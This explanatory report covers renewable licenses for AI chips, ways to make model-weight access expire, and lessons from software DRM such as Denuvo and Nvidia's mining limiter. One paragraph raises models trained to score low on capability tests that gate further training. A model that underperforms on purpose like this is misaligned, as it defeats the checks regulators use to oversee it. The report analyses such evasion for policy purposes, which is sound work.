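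Petrie's firmware scheme treats all work on a chip alike. Petrie therefore expects it to be simpler to build than Nvidia's 2021 restriction on mining cryptocurrency with some graphics chips, which had to tell mining from other work. The scheme relies on people to recognize that a model is dangerous and work out which chips are running it. If they can identify the owner, the regulator can stop issuing licenses for that owner's chips. If they can't, Petrie suggests delaying licenses more broadly, which would also halt a great deal of harmless work.

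Flexible guarantees could come somewhat closer to limiting capability itself. A guarantee processor might require a standard test of the model's abilities at intervals during training, and block further training if the score went too high. The processor would then be enforcing the test writers' judgment about capability. Developers might train a model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to this a very difficult open problem.

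Al Ramiah and colleagues defend using computation as a proxy for danger. Tests can miss hazards that nobody has thought to look for, whereas regulators can measure the amount of computation before training begins. The researchers accept that the proxy becomes less reliable as better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computation, and they want experts to revise the threshold regularly. Even with a well-chosen threshold, some harmless models would need a license and some dangerous ones would not.

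If only very large training runs need a license, refusing one can prevent a developer from making its next model but not from running its current one. To stop the current model, the authority would need to require a license for ordinary use as well, or control which devices could decrypt the model's weights. Petrie and colleagues propose the second option, which they call "controlled deployment".

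## How close are renewable chip licenses to being used?

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept for firmware licensing in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, owners would have it on new and existing chips within a year. For a hardware version, Petrie used the CNAS report's estimate of two to four years. These are rough estimates of how long the work would take once a manufacturer wanted to do it, and Petrie warned that chipmakers do not publish the details needed for better ones.

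The year passed, and Nvidia's chips still had no such lock. In December 2025 the company told Reuters that neither it nor any remote party could disable its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). "There is no kill switch," it added, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The hardware estimate runs to 2028, so that deadline has not passed. But a check that needs new circuits has to wait for a new chip design, and Nvidia releases one for data centers only every one to two years.

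### Prototypes and funding

The more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, got as far as a prototype. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecast from around the start of 2026, projects of this kind received about $4 million in November 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, two funders of AI safety work. Developers demonstrated an early device the same month. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also supported the work. By early 2026, however, the forecast found no active projects, which it attributed to high development costs and little prospect of revenue.

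A few startups are working on physical protection. Tamper Sec is developing defenses that operators can add to existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Either could help protect a licensing system, but someone would still have to build that system.

The same forecast estimates how long the strongest version would take if chipmakers cooperated and money were plentiful. It starts with the four to eight years CNAS had allowed for developing protection against attacks by states. It then subtracts about a year for progress since then, with little confidence, and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centers, for a total of six to twelve years from early 2026. Adding weaker, tamper-evident parts to existing machines, with occasional inspections, might take three to eight years. Both ranges describe what is feasible,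 and the forecast does not predict immediate funding or cooperation. Capable AI could speed up the engineering, which makes the later dates especially uncertain.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

While licensing stalled, Nvidia built an optional service that lets data center operators monitor their chips. It announced the service in December 2025 and later named it Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program on its servers. The program sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud, where the operator can see all its GPUs on one dashboard. Wccftech reported that the service can also indicate which country a chip is in.

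Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026, free of charge, for its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It published the agent's source code so that operators could check what data they were sending. According to daily.dev, the tool's attestation feature worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips at launch. That excluded the older H100, a Hopper chip whose security features Petrie had thought sufficient for firmware licensing.

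Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) described the service as read-only, unable to change a GPU's settings or behavior. If a chip turns up in a forbidden country, Nvidia or the government can investigate, but the chip keeps running in the meantime.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neocloud" providers outside the United States. These are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The tool is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, audits them. Nvidia gave no start date. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

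Those providers will no longer have a choice about installing Fleet Intelligence, but the chips they already have would keep working if they stopped reporting, which in a licensing scheme is called failing open. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips.

Customers may accept the requirement if it helps them buy chips. In November BIS began requiring licenses for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the rules would slow sales to honest customers, but said the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval. Petrie had similarly expected chipmakers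 to build in licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. But reporting a chip's location is only a small burden on its owner, and buyers might want a much larger concession before accepting a chip whose license a foreign government could let lapse.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement: within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably check whether anyone had illegally diverted them.

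The definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and Commerce would decide which to require. Periodic visits to the buyer's data center would qualify, so Commerce could meet the requirement without changing the chips. The most demanding option would make a GPU signal its location whenever it came online. Even that would only help officials find a diverted chip, and they would need another way to stop it.

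Rehman, who says they have no legal experience, supports the bill's aim but wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because an owner who can predict a visit can move the chips beforehand. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and suspects that industry pressure made them longer than in the 2025 version. If the bill became law around the new year, Commerce would have until roughly the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

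By early December the bill was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, along with two other chip measures. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century. But Congress had not yet released the final text, so the requirements could still change.

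One of the companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. China had already objected in July, when lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Nvidia's position in Washington had weakened by then. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee on December 3 that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. At the same hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million the previous year lobbying against an earlier chip bill. If that figure is right, Nvidia spent more fighting that bill than the flexible-guarantee projects received in their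 2024 funding round.

### Could the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's own representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster made the claim in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes.

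Foster wants the bill to pass and was describing the conversations from memory. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about the conversations. Still, his account is plausible, since Nvidia already offers software that can show customers which country their chips are in.

The association's doubts are more reasonable when the chips' owner is dishonest. A monitoring program installed by the customer works well for a company that wants to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would want to remove it. The association also represents companies that may not have a tool like Nvidia's. Both sides were discussing ways to locate chips, so Foster's account does not establish that Nvidia could easily make its chips depend on a renewable license.

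Foster plans to propose a bill closer to that in 2027. It would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. For this to work as periodic reauthorization, the licenses would also have to expire. If a chip checked a permanent license only once, officials would be no better able to stop the chip later than they are now.

### Nvidia's objections and the H20

In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over an alleged "backdoor", a hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the chip for Chinese data centers and kept its performance within US export limits. The regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, which could supposedly serve as a remote kill switch, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.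 Some people in Washington wanted Nvidia to add such a feature, and a US lawmaker had proposed requiring location checks on AI chips and restrictions on when they could start up.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded in August with a blog post denying the Chinese allegation and rejecting the American idea. He argued that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure, because a hostile party that learned to operate it could use it against the chips' owners. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave the authorities a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argued that the existence of a government backdoor had by itself damaged confidence in the technology.

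Some supporters of kill switches compare them to the feature that lets people erase a lost phone remotely. Reber rejected the comparison because the phone's owner chooses whether to turn that feature on. Nvidia preferred optional software that users control. Its decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence weakens the "optional" part of that position, although the tool still cannot shut anything down.

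Petrie had already answered some of these objections. Licensing requires occasional reports and new license files, but owners could automate most of this work, and Petrie argued that they would probably prefer licensing to giving regulators remote access for monitoring and control. Each license could require signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group, to make a stolen signing key less dangerous. Petrie also wanted outside auditors and independent researchers to test the design, because chipmakers might care more about keeping costs down. Developers of flexible guarantees have proposed publishing their entire design so that buyers can check it for backdoors.

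These are good answers to the fear of a secret backdoor, and an offline license also gives outsiders no channel for sending a shutdown command. But a buyer who inspected every circuit and found nothing hidden would still depend on a foreign authority to issue the next license. If the American government were that authority, a published design would openly give it the kind of power that China's regulator accused Nvidia of hiding.

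The risk of losing Chinese customers may matter less than it did in 2025. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest reported quarter. The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales of its better chips there. But Nvidia's many customers in other countries could also decide not to rely on an American license.

### From location checks to licenses

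Knowing a chip's location would help an authority decide whether to renew its license, but most of the system for carrying out that decision does not yet exist on Nvidia's chips or in US law.

| What renewable licensing needs | What existed in early December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a chip's identity and condition | Fleet Intelligence, with cryptographic checks on newer chips | Equivalent checks on older chips, and proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses |
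| A lock | Signed firmware that could contain one | A routine that stops the chip when it has no valid license |
| A meter and a record of used licenses | Clocks on every chip, and some protected memory on the H100 | A tamper-resistant meter, and enough memory that the owner cannot rewrite |
| An issuing authority | BIS, which approves exports | Secure signing keys, a register of chips and owners, and a way to issue licenses on a large scale |
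| A legal duty | A bill on locating exported chips, close to passage | A law requiring owners to install the lock and renew their licenses |
| Confidence that the lock will hold | An early prototype of a different design | Independent attacks on a finished product, and physical protection where owners may resist |

The lock has to be in the hardware or in firmware that the chip verifies for itself. Nvidia could not just add it to the Fleet Intelligence agent, because customers run the agent on their own servers and could delete it. Fleet Intelligence also relies on a connection to Nvidia's cloud, but a licensing system would have to work in isolated data centers too.

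The issuing authority could start work before the best hardware was ready. Petrie proposed using the same license file for the firmware and hardware versions, so a regulator could set up its application process for the firmware version and keep it when the hardware arrived. Adding the lock to chips already in use would take longer if their owners objected. Petrie suggested requiring the update through a legal order or making it a condition of keeping the warranty.

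## Can a copy of a model's weights be made to expire?

A copy of a model's weights doesn't expire by itself, because the numbers in the file don't change over time. A developer could write an expiry date into the file, but it would matter only if the program that loads the file checked it, and whoever runs the program can usually remove the check. However, a key that decrypts the weights can expire, and so can a device's permission to use that key.

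Encryption does not fully solve the problem, because the weights normally have to be decrypted while the model runs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* points out that the multiplications and additions involved in running a model need direct access to the weights' values. A customer who can save the decrypted weights can keep running the model even if the next key is refused.

### Earlier attempts at expiring data

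Computer scientists had already faced this problem with emails and documents. In 2005 Radia Perlman, a network engineer at Sun Microsystems, proposed the Ephemerizer, a server that issues encryption keys with expiry dates. The recipient of a message needs the server's help to decrypt it. On the expiry date the server destroys its private key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including copies on forgotten backup tapes. But the design relies on the recipient to let the message disappear, because a recipient who saves the readable text before the deadline can keep it.

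Users also had to trust the server's operator to destroy the keys. In 2009 Roxana Geambasu and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to remove that need with a system called Vanish. It encrypted each message with a random key, split the key into pieces and scattered them across Vuze, a file-sharing network of about a million computers. Those computers discarded stored data after about eight hours, so the key would disappear without anybody deleting it.

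In 2010 Scott Wolchok and colleagues showed that an outsider could join the network that stored the pieces of Vanish's keys and save them before they disappeared. They could recover the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages, at about a hundredth of the cost Vanish's designers had estimated. The network's computers normally deleted old data, but nothing forced every participant to do so. Like other data, a key expires only if everyone who holds it destroys it.

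### Time-locks and quantum leases

Cryptographers can tie a file to a date in one direction. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a time-lock puzzle, whose solution is the key to an encrypted file. To solve it, the recipient starts with the number 2 and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*:

2<sup>(2<sup>*t*</sup>)</sup> mod *n*

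Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using a thousand computers is no faster than using one. The puzzle's creator can use the prime factors of *n* as a shortcut, and so can create a puzzle in moments that takes years to solve. The delay is only approximate. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to take 35 years, and Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

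A time-lock delays when somebody first learns the key to a file. It can't make them forget the key later, so it can't revoke their access.

A scrambled program that checked the date would not help either. The computer's owner could give it a false date or restore an earlier copy, which would have no record of anything since. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum concluded that software alone could not provide programs that work only once, because anyone can copy software and run it again. Their solution needed a simple memory device that can be read only once.

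Quantum physics offers a possible exception, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In 2020 Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa used this fact to define secure software leasing. The owner encodes a program in a quantum state and lends it to a customer to run. When the lease ends, the customer returns the state and the owner tests it. In a secure scheme, if the returned state passes the test, the customer cannot have kept a second copy that still runs in the authorized way.

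Ananth and La Placa proved that secure leasing is possible, under certain cryptographic assumptions, for a narrow class of programs, such as those that recognize a single secret input, as a password check does. Anne Broadbent and colleagues removed the assumptions for a similar class in 2021. But Ananth and La Placa also proved, again under assumptions, that some programs cannot be leased securely, even though nobody could reconstruct them from their outputs. These proofs don't cover large language models. Leasing also depends on the customer returning the program. A customer who refuses still has a working copy, and the owner learns only that it wasn't returned.

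### Encrypted weights on a customer's machine

For ordinary data, then, expiry depends on hardware whose memory the owner cannot read or reset. Confidential computing provides an approximation that companies can already buy. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a reference architecture, a blueprint for other companies to follow, that uses it to run a developer's secret model in a customer's data center. The customer keeps sensitive data on its own premises, and the developer keeps control of the weights. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps, which come down to these:

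1. The developer encrypts the weights, prepares the software that will run them, and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The customer starts that software in an isolated virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the host machine cannot look into. The encrypted weights can sit on ordinary storage.
3. A verifier sends a fresh nonce. The machine answers with signed evidence of its processors, firmware and software, tied to that nonce.
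4. If the evidence matches the approved values, a key server sends the model key over a secure channel.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins answering requests.

According to Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, changing the drivers or the program that runs the model changes the evidence, so the key server withholds the key until someone approves the new version. The customer's staff can relaunch the virtual machine in an emergency, but Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* specifies that this does not give them a readable key or let them bypass the developer's restrictions.

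The published steps end when the model starts running. In one test in Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the developer disables a model's key, and decryption is expected to fail during startup. A model that is already running has its key, so unless the developer's software checks for permission again, the model can keep running until the next restart, and the customer decides when that happens.

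The Weight Custody Manifest, a design published in September 2026, adds the missing renewal. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it as an open standard that other companies could adopt. The manifest is a signed list of the conditions for releasing a model's key, and it identifies the exact weights they apply to. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the running software must renew its authorization at set intervals. If it fails to renew, it must stop answering requests and wipe its key. With a one-day interval, a refusal to renew would take effect within about a day.

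Renewal needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back, and Siddique tells companies to connect the system to a suitable time source. Companies must also confirm that the key has been erased from memory, which the standard's sample code alone cannot do. The decrypted weights must be erased too, since they work without the key. Attestation shows only which program is running. If the approved program can export readable weights, the customer can make a copy that later refusals to renew will not affect.

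The standard is at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. It comes with 91 checks of the standard's logic, but none of them tests the cryptographic evidence from a GPU. OPAQUE says it also ran the key exchange on a real Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Those runs involved releasing a key, which is easier to demonstrate than removing one from a large model that has been running for weeks.

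All these designs move trust from the customer to other parties. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes several dangers from its protection, including physical attacks, flaws in the software that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the key server. In Nvidia's virtual-machine version, the key server is on the customer's premises, so if the customer's employees administer it, the developer depends on them to carry out a refusal. Everyone also depends on the chipmaker. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an outside study of the company's Hopper chips, found the system hard to analyze because Nvidia has not published full specifications.

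### Frontier models on customers' premises

Developers have begun to install leading models this way. In May 2026 Nvidia announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers in customers' data centers, with Nvidia's confidential computing protecting the model and the customer's data. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* identified the model as Gemini 3 Flash. SpaceXAI planned to offer its latest models on Dell equipment with the same protection. ServeTheHome reported that OpenAI, Mistral and others had also announced on-premises versions of their models with Dell, although some models in Dell's range have open weights, which don't need to be kept secret.

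The technology has advanced quickly. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs, which the largest models require. Smaller companies also use confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes how Deepgram, which makes voice models, keeps its weights encrypted on customers' premises while the models are in use. An engineer at ElevenLabs, another voice AI company, told Fortanix, which supplies the key-release software, that the arrangement let governments, hospitals and banks run ElevenLabs' models on their own servers.

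These companies mainly promise that a customer can use the model but cannot read or copy its weights. Expiry is a separate feature, and a developer may not want it. Petrie and colleagues describe a case where expiry would make the offer less attractive. A leading AI developer could install its model on protected devices in another country and give that country's government permanent, private use of it. The government could not copy or alter the model, and the developer could not take it away. A rival state might accept this offer instead of building its own model, but it would be unlikely to accept access that expired every month.

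### Giving out weights but keeping control

*OML*, by contrast, proposes models that anyone could download but nobody could use properly without the owner's permission. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, use the name for models that are open-access, monetizable and loyal, meaning that they obey their owner's rules. To ask a question *x*, the user first sends the owner a coded form of it, *h*(*x*), which need not reveal the question. If the owner approves, it uses its secret key *k* to make a permission token:

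*p<sub>x</sub>* = σ(*h*(*x*), *k*)

The model answers normally when a question comes with its matching token, and poorly when it doesn't. Because each token works for only one question, the owner could end a user's access after any question by issuing no more tokens. Old tokens would still work for the questions they were made for.

The obvious design, a signature check in front of an ordinary model, fails because anyone who has the file can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues want to build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would cost as much as training the model again. The main uncertainty is whether anyone can do this for a large model.

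| Claim | How well supported |
|---|---|
| No scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers | Proved |
| A secure scheme exists if a powerful kind of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, exists for the model | Proved, but only on that condition |
| The owner has to limit the number of authorized answers | Proved for a simplified form of learning |
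| Ordinary code scrambling will stop a determined attacker | No proof, and Cheng and colleagues rate its resistance as low |
| Secret test questions can reveal unlicensed public use | Tested on a model with about 7 billion weights |
| A large, freely downloadable model can refuse every unauthorized question | A goal for years of research |

The limit on answers is there because of distillation. To prevent an accurate imitation, the owner has to keep the number of authorized answers *N* below

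*c* × (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε<sup>2</sup>

where *d* measures the model's complexity, ε is the error in the imitation, and δ is the chance that the imitation misses that accuracy. By this formula, an imitation with half the error takes about four times as many answers. The theorem does not give a value for the constant *c*, so it cannot tell a developer when to stop. It does mean that even a perfect lock on the weights would slowly lose its value as users collected answers.

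Cheng and colleagues also considered protected hardware but thought it unsuitable for models with billions of weights because the necessary GPUs were not yet on the market. That judgment is now out of date, as the Gemini preview shows. Their most secure option is fully homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The weights would stay encrypted even while the model ran, so the customer would never have a readable copy to save. Only the owner could decrypt the model's answers, so the owner could end access by refusing to decrypt them.

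Cheng and colleagues estimate that the method takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as ordinary computation, but it is getting faster. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, announced on November 30 that the company Belfort could run a model with 8 billion weights on encrypted data at two tokens, or word fragments, per second. That was more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. But Belfort's system hides the user's questions from the company that runs the model, and the user holds the key. To control a distributed model, a developer would have to reverse this arrangement and hold the key, so customers would need the developer's help to read every answer.

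OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects and penalizes unauthorized use afterward instead of blocking it in advance. They train a model to give particular responses to a set of secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that offer the model to the public sign a license, put down a deposit and report each use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to services open to the public. If a service gives the expected response but has no record of permission for that question, its operator loses the deposit.

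If an operator leaves a fraction α of its use unreported, the chance that *n* secret questions will expose it is 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>. Fifty questions would have about a 99.5% chance of exposing an operator that hid 10% of its use. In the tests, the model could hold about 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and roughly half or more survived ordinary further training. This method might work well for collecting fees from businesses, but it would do little against a group that ran the model in private, where no inspector could question it, or that cared more about causing harm than about losing a deposit.

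Locks that developers train into the weights have generally fared badly against people who are able to retrain or alter the model.

### Expiry dates on open weights

For an ordinary open-weight model, an expiry date is only a term in the license. To enforce it, the developer would have to find out who was still using the model, without account or request records, and then sue in a court with jurisdiction over that person. A large company selling a product built on the model would have good reason to comply, but an anonymous user abroad would have very little. The legal claim itself might be uncertain, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a training algorithm produced.

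Existing licenses for model weights seldom set an expiration date. Meta's Llama licenses allow the company to end the agreement if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model, but a user who follows the terms can keep using it indefinitely. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source license that grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission. OpenAI could put an end date in the license for a later model, but it could not add one for the copies of gpt-oss that people already have.

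## What does software licensing show about expiring permission?

Software companies have long faced the same problem, because a program costs almost nothing to copy and runs on a machine the seller never sees. Since about 1980, sellers have tied many programs to something harder to copy, such as a physical object or a reply from the seller's server. These methods, known as digital rights management (DRM), have delayed copying and given businesses a reason to pay. But they have rarely stopped a determined person for good when the whole program was on that person's computer.

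### What each lock makes the user depend on

A dongle is a small device that plugs into the customer's computer, and the program checks for it and won't run without it. Makers of expensive engineering and music software like dongles because they work without an internet connection. Some contain a clock or a counter, so the seller can rent out a program for a fixed period, much as a chip license would ration computation. The customer depends on an object that can break or go missing. Dongles are hard to duplicate, but pirates have released altered copies of many programs that are supposed to need them.

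A license server is a computer on a company's own network that lends out a limited number of permissions to run a program. If a firm has bought 20 licenses for a design program, the twenty-first engineer has to wait until a colleague closes the program. Nobody can start it if the server is down. Because the customer usually runs the server, the seller also relies on its contract and its right to audit. These work fairly well against an established company with money and a reputation to lose.

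With online activation, the program identifies the customer's machine to the seller's server, which sends back a permission that works only on that machine. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, Denuvo, a widely used lock for PC games, may require a new activation when the owner changes the computer's parts. Too many changes can lock a paying customer out for 24 hours. Some Linux players of the game *Pragmata* reached a five-machine limit because each new version of a compatibility program counted as another machine. Once activated, many games would run offline for months or longer, so the seller had little power to withdraw them.

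Subscription software repeatedly checks with the seller that the license is still valid, so the customer depends on an internet connection, the seller's servers and continued payment. Some functions can continue after a missed check. Microsoft's Office programs, for example, will still open and print documents but won't edit them.

In April 2026 the publisher 2K reportedly added expiring permissions to games that people had already bought. Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* describes a permission that expires after 14 days in *NBA 2K26* and two other titles, after which the game won't load until the player goes online for a new one. This is almost exactly the form of periodic reauthorization proposed for AI chips, with an exposure window of up to two weeks.

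### How Denuvo lost its lead

Before 2K's change, the time pirates needed to break a new game protected by Denuvo had fallen from months to weeks and then to days, according to Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026). On April 27, 2026, a public list of Denuvo games that nobody had yet broken or bypassed became empty.

The first bypasses of 2026 deterred some players because they required turning off some of Windows' security features. Then an anonymous cracker called voices38 began releasing conventional cracks for one game after another. McNally (2026) reported in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* that Denuvo sued in California in September over 26 games. The company first has to find out who voices38 is. Even if it wins, a judgment won't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

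It is too early to know how well the 14-day checks will resist bypasses. Video Games Chronicle reported a claim that the existing bypass cannot defeat them because each new permission must come from Denuvo's servers. Techdirt expected the people behind that bypass to defeat the checks anyway. Even if pirates cannot forge a permission, the program that reads it runs on their own computers, where they can try to modify it.

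The list that reached zero did not include games that need a live connection to a server. These games are harder to copy because the seller keeps an essential part of them, such as the shared world where players meet. Anyone who wanted to play without permission would have to rebuild that part. Hosted AI models have a stronger version of this protection because the user never receives the model.

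### Nvidia's mining limit

In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for Nvidia's graphics cards. On February 18, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that Nvidia would make its next card, the RTX 3060, less attractive to miners. The press release, reproduced by TechPowerUp (2021), said that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining speed by around 50%.

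Nvidia's RTX 3060 graphics card went on sale on February 25, 2021, with a limit on its mining speed. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported that by March 15 Nvidia had released a driver for developers that left out the limit. According to Notebookcheck, the driver raised the card's mining speed from 25 million calculations a second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies could still be downloaded. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* took this as proof that such a system is only as secure as its weakest part.

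Nvidia later used the limit on other cards. It removed the limit in October 2022 without mentioning this in the new driver's release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Mining programs that got around the limit were already in use, and Ethereum had stopped using mining a month earlier. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the new driver raised one card's speed from 75 million to more than 103 million calculations a second on a currency that uses nearly the same mining method as Ethereum had. The policy lasted about 20 months, but the original lock had held for only 18 days before Nvidia's mistake.

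A chip license would not have to recognize mining, but the same mistake could still defeat it. If a manufacturer accidentally signed firmware that contained no license check, a chip running that firmware would keep working without renewals. Petrie's later design, which puts the check in the chip's circuits, is less vulnerable to such errors, but an error in the circuits would be much harder to correct.

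### Why a temporary lock can be worth having

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, measured what Denuvo was worth to publishers before pirates cracked it. His study covers 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*. Pirates cracked some games quickly and others much later or not at all. Volckmann found no features, such as price or user ratings, that explained the difference. If the timing was close to random, comparing the revenue of cracked and uncracked games at the same age should show how much revenue the cracks cost publishers.

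According to TechSpot's summary of the results, a crack soon after release reduced a game's total revenue by about 20%. If Denuvo's copy protection held for at least 12 weeks, piracy cost the publisher almost nothing, because most sales had already taken place. Across the whole sample, Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue. heise online instead reports 15% as the average loss over the first 12 weeks and 20% as the median.

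Volckmann recommended removing the lock after three months, since by then it does little except annoy customers. Notebookcheck's *Decoding Denuvo's impact* adds that Denuvo's fees reduce the publisher's gain. Those fees grow with time, which helps explain why publishers often drop the lock a few months after launch. Volckmann's sample ends in 2022, so the estimates may be too high for periods when pirates can break games on the day of release.

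Even so, the study is good evidence that a lock can justify its cost even if it is temporary. Similarly, delaying access to an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could be valuable, even for a few months, if defenders used the time to repair their systems. During the Fable 5 dispute, one official gave roughly that reason for keeping Anthropic's models locked down.

### When the lock stops the wrong people

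On August 12, 2008, companies that had installed a recent update from VMware could not start their virtual machines and got an error message that the product had expired. VMware's software lets one physical server do the work of many, so businesses ran databases, email and other essential services on it.

VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) explains that the company had mistakenly left a "build timeout", an end date built into the code, switched on in the version it released. In a message reproduced by Strazzere (2010), VMware's chief executive, Paul Maritz, told customers, who had done nothing wrong, that the license expired when a server's clock reached midnight. According to Lowe (2008), in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, virtual machines that were already running should have been fine, but customers could not start others or move running ones between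 servers.

VMware withdrew the update and aimed to have an emergency patch ready by six that evening, California time. Until then, customers could set their clocks back, though VMware warned that this might break databases and mail servers. When asked whether it could open a licensing backdoor as an emergency measure, the company said its code didn't have one. Buyers of a licensed AI chip would want the same assurance, but without a backdoor the authority would have no quick remedy if renewals failed.

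The fixed date made the problem worse because every affected server reached it within about a day. Website certificates also have fixed end dates, and they have caused outages too. Petrie's firmware licenses run down with use, so they would not stop every chip at once.

Sellers have also cut off paying customers' access by closing servers. In 2008 Microsoft announced that it would no longer issue keys for songs from its closed MSN Music store. Customers would have been able to keep playing the songs on computers they had already authorized, but not to move them to a new one. After complaints, Microsoft agreed to keep the servers running for several more years. When Adobe switched off the activation server for an old version of its design software, it gave customers a replacement that needed no activation. Ubisoft's racing game *The Crew* became unplayable in 2024, even for people playing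 alone, when the company shut down its servers.

Such a closure takes effect sooner when the permission is shorter. A song or program with permanent activation may work until its owner replaces the computer, but a game with a 14-day permission would stop within two weeks. A bankrupt AI developer could leave its customers in the same position unless someone else had the means and the authority to issue renewals.

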